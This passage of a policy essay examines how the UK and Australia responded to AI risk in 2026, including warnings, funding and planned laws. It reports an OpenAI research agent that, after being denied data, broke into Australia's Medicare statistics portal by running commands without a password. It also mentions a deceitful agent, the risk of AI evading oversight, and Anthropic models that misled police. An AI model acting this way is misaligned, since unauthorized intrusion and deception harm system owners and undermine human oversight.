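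The institute has no legal power over the companies, however. In November a House of Commons committee listed ten gaps in British safeguards. Nobody can compel a company to give access to its models, report incidents and near misses, or stop unsafe development. The committee wants a law in the next parliamentary session and a separate regulator that could pause training and testing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The government has not promised such a bill. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) found the government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

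Four days later, in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister said the government took the warnings "extremely seriously" and would legislate wherever necessary. The accompanying Cabinet Office announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), named the risk that AI systems could evade human oversight. It said officials would consider covering that risk in a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament, and had begun work on how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents.

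So emergency planning for such an incident was just starting, more than a year after the Institute for Security and Technology's exercises on the subject. No comparable government exercise appears to be public. Britain's 2023 National Risk Register discussed AI only briefly, among its long-term risks, and gave misinformation and lost competitiveness as examples. As with the 2019 assessment of new diseases, planners had considered only a mild scenario.

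When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* On 28 November the Department for Work and Pensions said a cyberattack had forced it to take services offline. Two days later Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He said the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools had enabled it, though investigators had not yet established the cause.

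Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a review of every department's cyber defenses. He also asked the institute to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks. He wants the G20 countries to agree on safeguards next year. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* does not mention a frontier AI bill. The October budget had already given the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

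Britain has therefore taken the first three steps and part of the fourth. It has spent money and ordered reviews, which it could do without anyone's consent, but has not yet required anything of the companies. A committee led by the prime minister has far more authority than the board that was supposed to act on Exercise Cygnus, though that board also looked like progress when the government set it up.

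### Australia and the Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Someone at OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. After it was denied unpublished data on another agency's site, it found a way to run commands on Medicare's server without a password. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November.

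| Date (2026, Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke in, and government systems did not detect it |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security staff recorded the break-in after searching billions of old runs |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox |
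| 15 September | Staff confirmed the flaw that the agent had used |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public |

News that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government health portal took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It then knew for at least 29 days before telling Australia, and the government took the last nine to pass the message to the prime minister's office. Albanese had good reason to say he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay. He also said investigators would examine why government systems had missed the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

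OpenAI said in its email that one of its models had found the flaw and used it. But the company called the matter a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to an inbox meant for tips from members of the public. Staff began by checking whether the flaw was real, which was the correct procedure for a tip about a flaw. The government apparently had no procedure for a company reporting that its own AI had broken in, so staff handled the report like an ordinary tip.

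Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records, and that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". Near misses like this often encourage officials to relax, but the government set up a task force and a rapid review, and it plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. Australia seems to have moved through the second and third steps within days of hearing about the break-in.

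### Was it unreasonable to dismiss the warnings?

Officials who doubted the most frightening predictions had some evidence. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research within about two years, possibly with disastrous results. The group later graded its predictions and found that progress had been slower than in the scenario. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's claims, disputes the most alarming interpretations of recent models.

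The Forecasting Research Institute, however, which surveys AI experts and people with good forecasting records, has said that its median expert appears to be substantially underestimating progress. An official would therefore have been too relaxed if they relied on typical expert opinion and too alarmed if they used *AI 2027* as a timetable. Burnham's claim that AI is advancing "much faster than anyone expected", quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026), can't be right, because the *AI 2027* group expected even faster progress.

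Slower progress also gives governments less extra time than it seems to. If a scenario predicts a danger in 24 months and progress is two thirds as fast as predicted, the danger arrives after 36 months. A government that spends the first 24 months waiting to see who was right has only a year left to write and pass a law and hire people to enforce it.

These forecasts are mostly about how capable AI will become, and the break-ins of 2026 did not depend on that. Even if Marcus is right about all of AI's limitations, an agent still got into the Medicare portal. People who dismissed the danger of self-improving AI can fairly be judged by how accurate the forecasts turn out to be, but that is a poor way to judge officials who saw no need for companies to report accidents.

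The White House's opposition to the Utah bill is the hardest of these decisions to defend. The White House could reasonably object to a patchwork of state laws, but it had no national reporting rule to offer instead, and eight months later its own task force said that companies must report incidents immediately. Reporting takes little enough effort to be worth requiring even if serious accidents are unlikely. The bill might not have revealed the July attack any sooner, though, since OpenAI did not know about the attack at the time.

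Governments have a much better case for refusing the ban on the most powerful AI that some members of Congress want. A ban would be enormously expensive if the danger is small, and would need other countries to cooperate if the danger is large. Governments can reasonably ask for stronger evidence first, but they should then also want the incident reports and independent tests that would provide it.

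### Two ways of imagining the future

A September 2026 essay in the magazine Prospect suggests why people who believe a warning may still fail to act on it. It draws on Günther Anders, a philosopher who wrote about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Anders thought that people could make things whose effects they could not picture, and that someone could know a chain of events might kill everyone alive and still not find that morally real. He called this the "Promethean gap". According to the essay, AI is an especially hard case because nuclear war brings mushroom clouds to mind and pandemics bring hospitals, but "loss of control" is described in probabilities and technical terms.

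Anders's gap would lie between the second step and the third, and Burnham's change of mind fits it quite well. His government's institute had described a deceitful agent in August, but he took charge of the issue only after an attack on the department that pays benefits. A simpler explanation, though, is that the attack gave him new evidence and a political reason to act. Hertwig's experiments also suggest that a written description of a rare loss can move people, although losing points in a game is very different from what Anders had in mind.

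The essay then argues that the problem may be a clash between two kinds of imagination rather than a lack of it. People who want to speed up AI picture in detail a future of cured diseases, abundance and life on other planets. The investor Marc Andreessen has written that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". People with the opposing outlook, which comes from the catastrophes of the twentieth century, distrust any future so magnificent that people alive today start to look expendable.

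Trump clearly imagines that AI might become powerful, but the White House leans toward hopeful scenarios. On the day of the accord, he ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", to capture the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

Andreessen is right that delaying a useful medicine causes deaths, and a government should count that harm when it considers slowing AI down. But his argument applies only to measures that cause delay. Reporting an accident doesn't delay any medicine, so optimism about the future can't explain why governments had not required accident reports. Money and international competition, which the essay also mentions, explain this better.

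### How far do the parallels with 9/11 and COVID-19 go?

Like the FAA before 2001, American officials put a danger in the wrong category because they associated it with product releases. Governments have also mostly acted after an incident close to home, as South Korea did after MERS. Experts in government have again described a danger but had little power to address it.

AI has no past disaster that everyone recognizes. Officials before 2001 could study earlier hijackings and suicide bombings, and pandemic planners could study SARS and MERS. The known accidents with AI agents have mostly led to some lost data, embarrassment and extra work for staff. The Institute for Security and Technology complains that commentators have either been very alarmist about them or played them down. No runaway agent has led to a catastrophe, so nobody can calculate how often that happens. Hoefer argues that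 a good record of near misses would help, partly by showing which alarming events rarely lead to harm. Such a record could therefore support skeptics as easily as people who warn about AI.

The warnings are also unusual because they come from the heads of AI companies, who say publicly that their technology could be dangerous. TEPCO, by contrast, kept its tsunami estimate quiet. On 30 November Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed a law under which the government could block unsafe models. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Eleven days earlier he had been at the Nasdaq exchange ahead of Anthropic's expected stock market listing, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

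That timing shows why officials can't easily tell a sincere warning from advertising. Finn (2026), in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, sees cognitive dissonance in people who call AI incredibly dangerous but insist that they must build it as quickly as possible. Ferguson suspects that companies could use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

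Officials can allow for these motives by giving more weight to statements that go against the company's commercial interests. Anthropic had little obvious commercial reason to admit that its models had filed visa applications and misled the police. Amodei also says the company delayed part of its next model's training by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Such a delay puts a company at a disadvantage in a race, though outsiders have to take his word for the reason. An independent test is better evidence than either statement. Britain has the experts to run one, but they can do so only if the company agrees.
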